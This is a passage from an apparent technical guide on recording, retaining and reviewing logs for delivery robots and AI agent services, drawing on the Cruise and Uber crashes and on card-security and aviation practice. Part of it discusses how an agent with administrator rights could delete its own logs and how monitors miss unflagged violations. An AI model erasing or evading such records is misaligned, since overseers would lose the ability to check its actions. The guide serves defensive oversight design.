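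Nobody has measured how many injuries the better data would prevent, and the agency could not estimate the number. The cost is about two dollars a car, so the benefit need not be large to justify it.

Operators of other machines should use the same method to choose their own window rather than copy the 20-second one. The robot company could take 50 near misses, note how long before each trigger the first sign of trouble appeared, and choose a window long enough to cover 45 of them.

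### The rolling buffer

Constant overwriting is what lets a recorder save the seconds before a crash. On a delivery robot with a 30-second recording, it might work as follows:

1. The robot writes video and sensor readings into a block of working memory with room for 20 seconds.
2. When the block is full, each new reading replaces the oldest, so the memory always holds the latest 20 seconds.
3. A trigger fires, for example because the robot brakes above 5 m/s². The robot stops overwriting the block.
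4. It records the next 10 seconds into a second block.
5. It copies all 30 seconds to permanent storage with the time, the trigger and the software version, then starts again.

This procedure can fail in several ways. A crash may cut the power between steps 3 and 5, which is why car recorders carry capacitors. A second event may occur during the copying, so the robot needs spare memory to keep recording. If permanent storage is full, records of trivial events can overwrite the record of a serious one unless the software protects collision records.

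If a trigger fires too late, the buffer may no longer contain what caused the event. One trigger on the robots' list fires when a robot has been stationary for two minutes without a reply from an operator. By then, a 20-second buffer contains only video of the robot standing still. The remedy is to save a provisional clip whenever a robot stops unexpectedly and delete it if the robot soon moves on.

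### Storage for the robot fleet

The fleet's 1,600 robot-hours a day are 5.76 million robot-seconds. Suppose each robot records 100 signals of four bytes at 10 Hz:

*5.76 million × 100 × 4 × 10 = 23 billion bytes, or 23 GB a day*

Video at 5 megabits a second takes 0.625 megabytes a second. For a 30-second clip, that is just under 19 megabytes.

| What the company stores | Data per day, whole fleet |
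|---|---|
| 100 signals at 10 Hz | 23 GB |
| Continuous video | 3.6 TB |
| 30 seconds of video around each of 800 stops above 3 m/s² | 15 GB |
| 30 seconds of video around each of 32 stops above 5 m/s² | 0.6 GB |

Event clips from the harder stops take up about 1/6,000 as much space as continuous video. The signals are small enough to keep in full, and they let an analyst test new triggers on old data.

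Sending the video is harder than storing it, because each robot produces 18 GB a day, a lot to upload over a mobile network. A compromise is to leave the continuous video on the robot, where a 256 GB memory card holds two weeks of it. If a passer-by phones on Thursday about a robot that nearly hit her on Monday, staff can still retrieve the video, even if the robot never detected her and no trigger fired.

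### What a short clip left out

A clip can also mislead viewers. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had wrongly identified a side impact, and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop.

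The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise handled the aftermath, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report and the timeline in Luu's notes on it show what staff could see and when.

| Local time | Recording | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | Three-second clip with sound, sent to remote staff in Arizona | The collision |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14-second clip without sound | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the Cruise car's path, but no dragging |
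| From 10:17 p.m. | More than 100 photos and videos by a contractor at the scene, in the company's database by 2:23 a.m. | A trail of blood showing that the car had moved |
| 2:14 a.m. | 45-second video from nine cameras | The whole sequence, including the dragging |

For several hours, managers relied on the 14-second clip. Cruise issued a press release at 12:53 a.m. that did not mention the dragging, and its staff told reporters the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m. because it waited for all the car's other data to finish processing.

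There had been earlier evidence that the car kept moving after the impact. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that remote staff were connected live to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one operator saw and heard bumps and another saw the car pulling over, but the investigators could not interview either operator to confirm this. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had examined the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths.

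The short clip explains why the company didn't mention the dragging in the first few hours, but not after that. Senior leaders were discussing the dragging by about 7 a.m., yet the company kept showing reporters a slowed-down version of the clip into the afternoon. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

It is safer to record until the vehicle has stood still for a set time, such as 30 seconds, than for a fixed time after the trigger. The car began to pull over 1.8 seconds after the impact, so the clip presumably ended before then, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. A recording that ran for 10 seconds after the impact would have included the dragging. But the car could have continued for up to 100 feet, which would have taken almost nine seconds at its top speed of 7.7 miles an hour, and the recording would then have ended while the car was still moving.

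### Recording software agents

An AI agent's log should contain every action. A log of a robot's position can have gaps because the robot moves continuously, so an analyst can estimate where it was between readings. An agent's missing actions can't be inferred this way. If an agent lists a folder, deletes it and reports success, a log that records every second action may contain the first and third and omit the deletion.

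The remaining choice is which whole-session records, called traces, to keep. Large online services often keep a random 1% of traces and choose them at the start, so that each machine handling a request can immediately record it or skip it. This works for common faults. If 5% of sessions run slowly, about 10 of the 200 traces kept each day will show the problem.

A small random sample misses most rare failures. The agent service has two serious violations a day, and a random 1% sample keeps only one every 50 days on average.

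The alternative is to record every session in temporary storage and choose when it ends. The service can then keep every trace with a warning sign, such as a refused permission, a delete command or a user pressing stop, plus a random 1% of the rest for reviewers. Assume that a session contains 50 actions of 20 kilobytes each, or 1 megabyte in total, and that the rules flag 1,000 sessions a day:

| Method | Traces kept per day | Long-term storage per day | Serious violations kept |
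|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1%, chosen at the start | 200 | 0.2 GB | One every 50 days on average |
| Flagged sessions and 1% of the rest, chosen at the end | 1,190 | 1.2 GB | Both each day, if the rules flag them |
| Every session | 20,000 | 20 GB | Both each day |

Choosing which sessions to keep after they end saves only long-term storage, because the service still has to record and transmit everything. It also needs space for unfinished sessions. If a session lasts 15 minutes on average, about 210 are open at once and take up 0.2 GB, but agents that run for days would need much more. All the records of a session must reach one place before the software can decide whether to keep it, and records from a slow tool may arrive after that decision.

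The largest weakness is relying on the rules to flag which traces to keep. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong person may break no rule, and the complaint may arrive a week after the service deleted the trace. This service should instead keep every trace for at least 30 days and then decide which to keep longer. That takes 600 GB, which costs $12 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Searchable log databases usually cost far more, so the service can keep the full traces in plain storage and only a short summary of each in the database. Screenshots would raise the storage cost, since 50 images of 200 kilobytes each add 10 megabytes to every session.

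### Synchronised clocks

Investigators usually have to combine records from several machines, whose clocks may not match. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. If two robots met at a junction after a week without clock correction, their timestamps for the meeting could differ by more than 10 seconds.

Machines can correct their clocks against a time server. Over the internet, this typically keeps them within tens of milliseconds of the server's clock, and a delivery robot moves a few centimetres in that interval. Within one robot, each sensor reading should be stored with the time it was measured, because a camera image may take 0.1 seconds longer to process than a laser reading from the same instant.

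Small timing differences can matter in an investigation. Koopman points out that the Cruise documents give inconsistent times for the Nissan coming to a stop, from 0.2 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian to 0.4 seconds after. This leaves it unclear whether the Nissan stopped before or after the impact, though clock errors may not be the cause of the inconsistency.

A clock correction can give a later record an earlier timestamp, so each machine should number its records in sequence as well as timestamping them. For an agent, each record can also include the number of the action that caused it, so that a reviewer can trace a deletion back to the web page that led to it even if the clocks are wrong.

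### Storage that the system cannot alter

An agent with administrator rights can delete its own log, and a request to free up disk space may be enough to prompt it. A log stored beside the agent's data would be as exposed to deletion as PocketOS's backups were.

The first protection is to record actions outside the agent, for example in a gateway that all its commands must pass through. The gateway immediately sends each record to a separate account, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. Many storage services also offer a write-once setting, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from deleting records until a chosen date.

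The second protection makes changes visible. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a record's contents, and includes it in the next record. If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint from record 500 onward, so the operator should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour. The method cannot reveal an action that the software never logged.

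Vehicle recorders have a similar weakness. An IEEE engineering group warned in its comments on the 2026 rule that someone could delete or copy crash data through a car's diagnostic port, and asked for a standard that locks the data with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal.

The system should also log who reads the records. Quinn Emanuel could establish which employees had opened Cruise's incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photos of the blood trail. A forensic review also could not determine conclusively which video the company had shown to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

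### Privacy

Delivery robots film people who never agreed to it, and agent traces can contain emails, medical details and passwords. The rolling buffer reduces the privacy risk because it overwrites most of the video within seconds. NHTSA makes this argument for car recorders, which keep data only from crashes that trigger them and need not store anything that identifies a person. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may access them only under listed exceptions, such as safety research that does not disclose identities.

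Keeping two weeks of video on each robot's memory card reduces this protection somewhat. The company should encrypt the card in case someone steals the robot, and let staff retrieve video only for a named incident. For agents, software can replace passwords and payment card numbers with placeholders before storing a trace. The placeholder should show that a password was there, because using the wrong credential may be the violation.

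Write-once storage can conflict with a customer's legal right to have data erased. One solution is to encrypt each customer's traces with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer makes a valid request, which leaves the record in place but unreadable.

Privacy rules made up during an emergency can delay an investigation. Cruise told the contractor at the scene to bring in his phone instead of uploading his photos to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy. The photos reached the database about four hours after he arrived. A restricted folder, set up in advance, would have protected her privacy without the delay.

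### How long to keep the records

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Like Article 12, these articles do not apply yet.

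Six months is a legal minimum and may be too short for safety. In the worn-brake example, near misses took about 16 weeks to reach a dangerous level. To rule out a seasonal cause such as wet pavements, a reviewer would want the same weeks from the previous year, and so at least 16 months of counts. These counts take up almost no space and need not identify anyone, so there is little reason to delete them. A reasonable schedule for the robots might be:

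| Record | Kept for | Space needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video, on the robot | 14 days | 252 GB per robot |
| 100 signals at 10 Hz | 6 months | 4.1 TB for the fleet |
| Video clips of the 32 daily events | 2 years | 0.4 TB for the fleet |
| One-line event records and daily counts | Life of the fleet | Under 0.1 GB a year |

Deleting most logs after 30 days would be too early for an agent service that counts as high-risk. Keeping every trace for six months takes 3.6 TB, which costs $72 a month at the assumed price. Privacy is therefore a stronger reason than cost to delete traces sooner where the law allows it.

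Records connected with a serious event must be exempt from automatic deletion. Koopman found no mention in the Cruise documents of a methodical way to preserve evidence beyond downloading the car's data, and gives the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs as examples of what else to save. After a collision involving a delivery robot, the remote operator's messages, the settings in force that day and the video on any other robot nearby should therefore also be saved before the 14 days run out.

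## How often to review logs in predictable and changing environments

Retention limits the review interval, because a record helps only if someone reads it before the system deletes it. The delivery robots keep their video for 14 days, so a monthly review would find near misses whose video had already been deleted. Within the retention period, the organisation has to weigh the work of reviewing logs more often against the harm a fault does before anyone notices it.

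### A formula for the interval

Suppose a review costs C, new faults arise at a rate of λ (lambda) a day, and each fault costs h for every day that it goes unnoticed. If reviews are T days apart, reading costs C/T a day. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so it waits T/2 days on average before someone finds it. With λ new faults a day:

*cost per day = C/T + λhT/2*

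A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

*T = √(2C/(λh))*

For example, a review might take one analyst a day and cost $400. A typical fault, such as a misaligned laser scanner that makes a robot stop needlessly, might cost $500 a day in rescues and late deliveries. In a predictable environment, one new fault might appear every 100 days, so λ is 0.01 and the best interval is √160, or about 12.6 days. In a changing environment, one might appear every 5 days, so λ is 0.2 and the best interval is √8, or about 2.8 days.

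| Days between reviews | Cost per day with one fault in 100 days | Cost per day with one fault in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $403 | $450 |
| 3 | $141 | $283 |
| 7 | $75 | $407 |
| 14 | $64 | $729 |
| 30 | $88 | $1,513 |

The changing environment has 20 times as many faults but needs only about 4.5 times as many reviews (roughly the square root of 20), because more frequent reviews catch every fault sooner. With 4.5 times the reviews, each fault goes undetected for less than a quarter as long, so 20 times as many faults do only 4.5 times the harm. Reviewing 20 times as often would cut the harm further, to about $32 a day, but reading the logs would cost $632 a day.

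The total changes little near its lowest point. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by 25%, so a company can round 12.6 days to two weeks with almost no increase. The estimate of λ need not be exact either. An estimate that is four times too high halves the interval, which again raises the total by 25%.

At the best review interval, the daily cost of review equals the daily cost of the faults it finds, so an operator can check its schedule by comparing the two in its accounts. If it spends $30 a day on review, and the faults that review finds have been costing $300 a day, it is reviewing too rarely.

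The formula treats harm as proportional to time, which is a fair approximation for many security faults. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which sets security rules for organisations that handle payment cards, notes that the impact of an intrusion depends largely on how long it goes undetected.

The formula also assumes that a review finds every fault present. If a review finds each fault with probability p, a missed fault goes undetected for at least another full interval, and the average wait rises from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2). Catching half the faults in each review triples the average wait and shortens the best interval in the predictable environment from 12.6 days to 7.3. Reviewers also tend to pay less attention when they rarely find anything, so p may fall as faults become rarer.

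### Where the formula fails

A new deployment has no known fault rate to put into the formula, but the rule of three gives a cautious upper limit. If n days of careful review have found no faults, the true rate is below about 3/n a day with 95% confidence. After 15 days without faults, the rate could still be as high as 0.2 a day, or one fault every 5 days, so the company should keep reviewing about every three days. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 a day, which would justify an interval of 12.6 days, takes 300 days without faults. The calculation works only if conditions stay the same throughout, so a changing environment may never justify a long interval.

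Some faults get worse with time, so the daily harm they cause is not constant. For these faults, the timing rule gives a better limit on how long records can wait for review. In the worn-brake example, noticing the rise and fixing the brakes took 11 of the 16 weeks available, so the records could wait at most five weeks. A prudent company would review them much sooner.

The formula does not work for a single event that does all its harm at once. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and an earlier review would have helped only if it had found the missing safeguards before the command ran. Setting h very high gives a misleading answer. At $1 million a day and one fault in 100 days, the formula gives a review interval of about seven hours, which seems cautious but is thousands of times too long. The formula also uses averages, and a company cannot average out a death or a loss that would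 bankrupt it. These events need an automatic block or an alert, and reviews should look for the weaknesses that make them possible.

If software cuts the cost of a review from $400 to $1, the best interval between reviews falls to about 15 hours in the predictable environment and under three and a half hours in the changing one. It makes sense to run automatic checks almost continuously and have people review the logs at the longer intervals, since people can find problems the software's designers did not think of.

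### When to change the interval

Reviewing logs on a fixed schedule wastes effort in quiet periods and is too slow after a change. A software update, a new site, a new season or an incident should each prompt an extra review. For the delivery robots, a new season might mean wet leaves or darkness during the afternoon round. For an agent service, a new customer with unusual data is much like a new site.

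The extra review after an update can reveal a new kind of event right away, but a change in the rate of events takes longer to detect. The robot fleet has about two near misses a day. A count of four on the day after an update would mean very little, because random variation often produces it. Over a week, a doubled rate would give about 28 near misses instead of 14, which is hard to explain by chance. Reviewers should therefore start by reading individual records for kinds of event that nobody has seen before, and can wait a week to compare counts.

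Releasing an update to only 20 of the 200 robots limits the harm it can do, but evidence about its effects builds up more slowly. Those 20 robots would normally have 1.4 near misses a week in total, so comparing counts would take ten weeks to be as informative as one week with the full fleet. They would still produce about 80 stops above 3 m/s² a day, which one person could review in under an hour and a half at a minute each.

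The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, requires penetration tests, in which a tester attacks the network as an intruder would, at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change. Organisations that rely on barriers between their card systems and the rest of their network must also test those barriers every year, or every six months if they handle card data for other companies. The stated reasons for the shorter interval are that these companies' networks are larger, more complex and change more often, and that a breach could spread to many other organisations. By the formula, halving the interval is right if the fault rate multiplied by the daily harm is four times as high.

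The results of past reviews should also change the interval. Factories have done this for decades when they inspect samples from batches. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for such inspections, an inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection when two batches fail within five consecutive batches, and returns to normal when five in a row pass. Reduced inspection requires a longer good record and steady production.

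A robot company could adapt these rules as follows:

- Review every 7 days as normal.
- Review every 3 days after finding a serious event that fired no trigger, or after two of the last five reviews have found a new fault.
- Return to 7 days after five clean reviews in a row.
- Move to 14 days only after ten clean reviews at the normal interval, with no software update or new site in that time.

Five clean reviews at three-day intervals cover only 15 days, which is weak evidence. By the rule of three, they cannot rule out a fault every 5 days. With the costs assumed above, justifying a weekly interval from clean reviews alone would take about 92 clean days. Returning to weekly reviews after 15 days is reasonable only if the record from before the bad finding is still a good guide to the current fault rate. That is likely on a factory route, but there is little reason to expect it for an agent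 whose model and tools have since changed.

A run of log reviews that find nothing serious may also mean that the reviewers are missing things. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a penetration test that finds nothing is usually a sign of weak testing rather than a secure network. Many logs do contain nothing serious, but a long clean run is still a reason to check the reviewers' work before reducing it.

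### A chart for a rising event rate

Software can watch the counts between human reviews. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is well suited to this because it adds up small excesses that would look unremarkable in any single week. The delivery robots normally have 14 near misses a week, and the company wants to know if that rises to about 20. It picks a reference value roughly halfway between, 17, and updates a score every week:

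*new score = old score + this week's count − 17, or zero if the result is negative*

When the rate is normal, the count is usually below 17 and the score keeps falling back to zero. When the rate rises, the score climbs. The software tells a reviewer when it passes a limit, here 12. In this invented run, the underlying rate rises from 14 to 20 at the start of week 4:

| Week | Near misses | Score |
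|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 22 | 7 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 12 |
| 8 | 20 | 15 |

The score passes the limit in week 8, the fifth week at the higher rate. A simpler rule would send a message whenever a single week's count exceeded 25, which is the usual count plus three times its typical variation. None of these weeks exceeded it. If the true rate is 20 a week, the simpler rule takes about nine weeks on average to react, and the CUSUM takes about five. At the normal rate, either rule would give a false signal only once in several years, provided that near misses occur independently.

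A lower limit catches the rise sooner but gives more false signals. A reference value closer to 14 detects small increases better but large ones more slowly. In the worn-brake example, where near misses grow by 10% a week, the score would typically pass 12 after about six weeks.

The reference value and the limit should scale with the hours driven. Otherwise, if the company buys another 100 robots, the expected count rises from 14 to 21 and the score climbs, although no robot has become more dangerous. After a software update, the company should reset the score to zero but keep the old rate of 14 as its baseline. If it recalculates the baseline from the weeks after the update, any increase in the rate becomes part of the baseline, and the chart may not signal it.

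A falling event count is worth checking against a second chart, because there are several possible causes. The pavements may have become safer, worn brakes may no longer set off the braking trigger, or a third of the robots may have stopped sending records.

### Reading records that fired no trigger

The chart counts only events that a trigger recognised. It leaves out an undetected pedestrian, or a customer list that an agent emails to the wrong person, so someone also has to read records that no rule selected.

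The number required follows from a short calculation. If a problem occurs in a fraction p of records, the chance that one random record does not contain it is 1 − p, and the chance that n random records all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that product must be no more than 0.05:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

For a problem in one record out of 1,000, n is 2,995. A quick approximation is 3/p, which is the rule of three again.

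At 200 random sessions a day, the agent service would need 15 days to read 2,995 sessions, or 250 hours at five minutes each. For its serious violations, which occur in one session out of 10,000, it would need to read almost 30,000 sessions, which would take 150 days. If the reviewer recognises only half the cases, these numbers double. The records must also be chosen independently of one another, because 3,000 consecutive minutes from one robot on one street are weak evidence about the other 199 robots.

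One case shows that a problem exists but not how common it is. A single case among 2,995 records is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 118,000.

Risk-weighted sampling reduces the work by reading more of the records that look dangerous. Suppose the service's rules flag 1,000 of its 20,000 daily sessions because they contain a warning sign, such as a refused permission. A problem that occurs in one session out of 1,000 has 20 cases a day, and assume that 14 of them are among the flagged sessions:

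| | Flagged sessions | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Cases of the problem | 14 | 6 |
| Cases per 1,000 sessions | 14 | 0.3 |
| Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | 213 | about 9,500 |

Reviewers who read flagged sessions need 213 records to find the problem, instead of 2,995. But someone who forgets how the records were selected would conclude that the problem affects 1.4% of all sessions, 14 times the true figure. Weighting each finding by the number of sessions it represents corrects this error. If reviewers read 100 flagged sessions and 100 others each day, a case in a flagged session counts as 10 and a case among the others counts as 190. The estimate is then right on average, although a single case in the second group changes it a lot.

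If reviewers read only flagged sessions, they will miss any problem the rules don't flag, and weighting cannot correct for that. The misdirected customer list, for example, would go unnoticed until a customer complained. If reviewers also read 100 random unflagged sessions a day, they would probably find a similar problem affecting one session in 1,000 within a month. Splitting the review budget equally between flagged and random sessions is a reasonable start. The random share should be larger in a changing environment, where the rules go out of date sooner.

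### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had deliberately built into the car's braking system and recordings that Uber's supervisors rarely watched.

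The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of such an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and work out another path, or the human operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and when it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The braking that the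 software allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually, and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h).

The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will produce false alarms. It objects that Uber combined the delay with the ban on braking when it could only soften a crash, and had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. After the crash, Uber gradually shortened and then removed the delay, and reported no increase in false alarms. The later tests had a top speed of 25 miles an hour instead of 45, so they do not prove that the delay had been unnecessary, but they suggest that Uber could have measured the false alarms it was worried about and tried a shorter delay.

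The design relied on the operator to brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. They named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

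A camera inside the car recorded all of this, as it did on other trips. Uber said managers checked recordings at random, but it could not document how often, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, of whom nine lost their jobs and nine received more training.

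We can't tell how common phone use was from those 18 cases without knowing how many recordings managers watched. Finding 18 cases in 100 random trips would mean it was common, while finding 18 in 10,000 would mean it was rare. A review log should therefore include the reviews in which managers found nothing.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of this operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, no colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Her clean record was weak evidence of safe operation, because Uber was unlikely to check on her unless someone else complained.

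Reviewing a small random sample would have taken little time. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, so watching one random two-minute clip of each operator every week would have taken about eight and a half hours a week. If an operator watched her phone on one trip in ten, often enough that any clip from that trip would show it, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one weekly clip showed her doing so in the 20 weeks before the crash.

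At the start of those 20 weeks, in September and October 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. This change should have prompted closer review, because the remaining operator had more to do and no colleague in the car to notice if she used a phone. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person made the lack of oversight more harmful.

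When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had put two people back in each car and installed a camera that detected when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. It sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and could see whether the same person looked away every night. The chime could interrupt a glance that a weekly review would find days later.

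### Review schedules in other industries

Airlines review flight data far less often than the formula might suggest for a machine that can kill hundreds of people. In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely analyses data from ordinary flights as well as those on which something went wrong. According to *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), software searches the data for exceedances, which are departures from the aircraft's limits or the airline's procedures, and can grade each one as low, medium or high. Airlines typically compile the results at least monthly and look for trends.

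*CAP 739* (2013), the CAA's handbook on the subject, gives an example of grading. If an airline's procedures require an aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet, triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet distinguish a slightly late crew from an exceptionally late one. The handbook also recommends estimating each event's risk instead of just counting events. It suggests that banking at 50 degrees at 400 feet might be as serious as a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and banking at 30 degrees at 5,000 feet a tenth as serious. These weights are informed guesses, but they make a dangerous event easier to notice among many trivial ones.

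Airlines also keep a selection of measurements from every flight, so an analyst can see a trend before any measurement crosses a trigger level. In one of the CAA's examples, a new procedure makes aircraft descend so fast that they nearly set off the ground warning. The airline changes the procedure, then checks that the descents have improved and that the problem has not moved elsewhere.

Monthly review of flight data is probably acceptable because it only needs to catch slow hazards. Pilots and cockpit warnings handle anything that could cause a crash within seconds, and aircraft and procedures rarely change. The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* specifies analysis frequent enough to allow action on significant safety issues, rather than a fixed interval, so a month may be too long for some issues.

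Flight data monitoring depends on the cooperation of the crews whose flights are recorded. The airline agrees with its pilots how it will use the data, and usually only one trusted person may identify the crew involved in an event and talk to them. A robot company that reviews the work of remote operators could copy this arrangement, while keeping an exception for gross negligence, as the CAA does.

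Payment card companies must review their most important logs every day. WithPCI's *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*, an unofficial copy of that part of the card security standard, lists all security events and the logs of critical systems, systems that handle card data, and systems that perform security functions. Securitm, which also reproduces the standard, explains that many breaches go undetected for months and that daily checks, including on weekends and holidays, reduce the time an intruder has.

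Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has required automated tools for the daily log review. Manual review is difficult even for one or two systems, according to the guidance that WithPCI reproduces. Organisations choose how often to review less important logs, but they must base the choice on a documented risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?* explains this rule and gives print servers and stock-control systems as examples of what it may cover.

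FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires providers to review audit logs "at least weekly", according to Cloudaware's *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*. The same minimum applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it should not be read as the recommended frequency for a dangerous system. Providers must also adjust their level of review when credible information points to a change in risk. The weekly minimum may be phased out, because FedRAMP's 2026 guidance appears to place log review under separate rules for detecting and responding to vulnerabilities.

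If each review costs $400 and a fault occurs once every 100 days, then by the formula a weekly review is best when an unnoticed fault costs about $1,600 a day, and a daily review is best when it costs $80,000 a day. Stolen card numbers could plausibly cost that much, but a misaligned scanner on one delivery robot would not.

None of these schedules was written for robot fleets or AI agents. For agents, Rao and colleagues still list how often to review logs as an open question. In one published example, OpenAI's monitor reviews its internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of their end. This check is automatic, so it is comparable to the card industry's automated tools, not to an airline's monthly analysis. It fits the formula's result that reviews that use few resources should be frequent, but it does not show how often people should read a sample of the interactions the monitor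 passed as harmless.

### Suggested review intervals

The table below combines the formula and practices described above and is not a standard. It is based on $400 per human review and one new fault every 100 days in a predictable environment or every 5 days in a changing one. The exact results are in brackets, and an organisation should replace them with results calculated from its own figures.

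| What is under review | Predictable environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|
| Events that could kill, seriously injure or destroy data before any review | Automatic stop or block, with an alert; a person reads every record by the next day | The same, but a person reads every record the same day |
| Serious faults, costing about $5,000 a day | Twice a week (4 days) | Daily (0.9 days) |
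| Moderate faults, costing about $500 a day | Every two weeks (12.6 days) | Every three days (2.8 days) |
| Minor faults, costing about $50 a day | Monthly, if the records last that long (40 days) | Weekly (8.9 days) |
| Near-miss counts on a CUSUM chart | Update weekly | Update weekly and reset after each software change |
| Random records that fired no trigger | About 3,000 every three months | About 3,000 a month |
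| First review after an update, new site or incident | Next day, then after a week | Same day, then daily for a week |

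## Deciding which events raise an alert at once

Scheduled review suits harm that builds up over days or weeks. For faster harm, an operator has to decide in advance whether an event should interrupt a person or make the machine act automatically. People can respond urgently to only a few interruptions a day, so much of the work is identifying events that don't need one.

### Four outcomes

For each event on its list, the operator can ask these questions in order:

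1. Can the event cause harm, or more harm, before the next review? If not, the system only logs it.
2. Could a person change the outcome in time? If not, the system must stop or block the action by itself.
3. Could the person's response wait for the next working shift? If so, the event becomes a same-day ticket, an entry in a queue that staff clear every working day. If not, it becomes a page.

Answering the second question requires a realistic estimate of response time. Suppose an on-call engineer takes 5 minutes to answer a page, 10 to understand the records and 5 to cut off an agent or take a robot out of service. Any event that can cause harm within 20 minutes of detection then needs an automatic response.

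A ticket can wait as long as the longest gap between shifts. If the office closes from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, that gap is 64 hours. A fault on Friday evening that could hurt someone on Saturday therefore has to trigger a page, even if a ticket would be enough for the same fault on a Tuesday morning.

| Outcome | Delivery robots | Agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Person inside the stopping distance; bumper contact; laser scanner stops sending data | Command to delete a backup; password sent to an outside address |
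| Page | Robot stationary in a road with no reply from an operator | Agent halted after repeated blocked attempts; monitoring software has crashed |
| Same-day ticket | Brakes weaker than commanded, but still within the safe limit | Daily check finds no backup out of the agents' reach |
| Log only | Sharp stop for a dog, without contact | One refused command that the agent does not repeat |

The questions sort events by how soon they could cause harm rather than by severity. Losing a customer's data is worse than blocking a road for ten minutes, but a missing backup does no harm until another fault deletes the original. Until someone restores the backup, the service can suspend its agents' permission to delete. The robot in the road may cause a crash in the next few minutes.

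Some events need two outcomes. Bumper contact stops the robot immediately and then pages someone, because the person it hit may need an ambulance.

Google advises, in its guidance on monitoring, that every page an engineer receives should require thought. If engineers respond to every page about a frozen camera by restarting the camera, the robot should restart it and log the event. Google also advises against alerting people merely because something looks odd, except in security audits of very narrow parts of a system.

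An automatic response can cause harm too, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. When detection is uncertain, a milder response may be better than a full stop. A robot with an uncertain detection 3 metres ahead can slow from 1.5 to 0.75 metres a second, which doubles the time to collision from two seconds to four. An agent service can hold deleted files for 24 hours before erasing them, so that a person can reverse a deletion that would otherwise have needed to be blocked.

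### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A detector that interprets an agent's transcript makes mistakes more often than a bumper switch, which is rarely wrong. When violations are rare, even a small error rate produces mostly false alerts.

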